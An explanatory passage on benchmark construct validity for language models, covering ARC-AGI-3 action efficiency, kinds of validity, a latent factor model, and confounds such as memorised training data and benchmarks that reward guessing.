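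ARC-AGI-3 defines success by how few actions a player needs as well as by whether it finishes. In the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest setting used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### Whether a test measures what its name claims

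That caution concerns *construct validity*, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, describes as whether a test measures what it is intended to measure. Psychologists developed formal ways to assess it for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the abilities of language models in the same way. For example, researchers can only infer a model's reasoning ability from how it does on particular tasks.

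The review distinguishes several kinds of validity. A test has *face validity* if it looks like a sensible test of the ability in question, and *content validity* if its tasks represent every important part of that ability. SWE-bench Verified has good face validity because fixing real bugs is an obviously sensible test of software engineering. Its content validity is weaker because a model receives only a written report and the code, whereas an engineer can ask what the user wanted. This is partly why the tests that demanded unstated details caused trouble.

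Other checks compare scores across tests. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other (*convergent validity*). Scores on these benchmarks should be less closely related to scores on tests of different abilities (*discriminant validity*). Both ideas go back to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

The simplest mathematical version is the *latent factor model*. It treats a model's score on test j as

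xⱼ = λⱼf + eⱼ

where f is the ability that nobody can observe, λⱼ is how strongly the test depends on it, and eⱼ is everything else that affects the score. If f and the scores are on a standard scale and the e terms are unrelated to f and to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λ values. Two mathematics tests with values of 0.9 and 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.72. If a test of tact correlated just as strongly with both, the three might be measuring something broader, such as how large the models are.

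The assumption about the e terms often fails for language models. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro both take their tasks from the histories of software projects, many of them public. A model that has memorised more of those histories will do better on both, and the correlation will look like convergent validity. Scores on benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" can also correlate partly because those benchmarks all favour models that guess.

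*Criterion validity* compares a test with an independent standard, so tests that share a flaw are less likely to satisfy it. For a coding benchmark, researchers could send passing solutions to the software's maintainers and count how many they would accept. If a model's score doubled but the maintainers accepted no more of its work, the benchmark would be a poor guide to whether training had made the model a better programmer.
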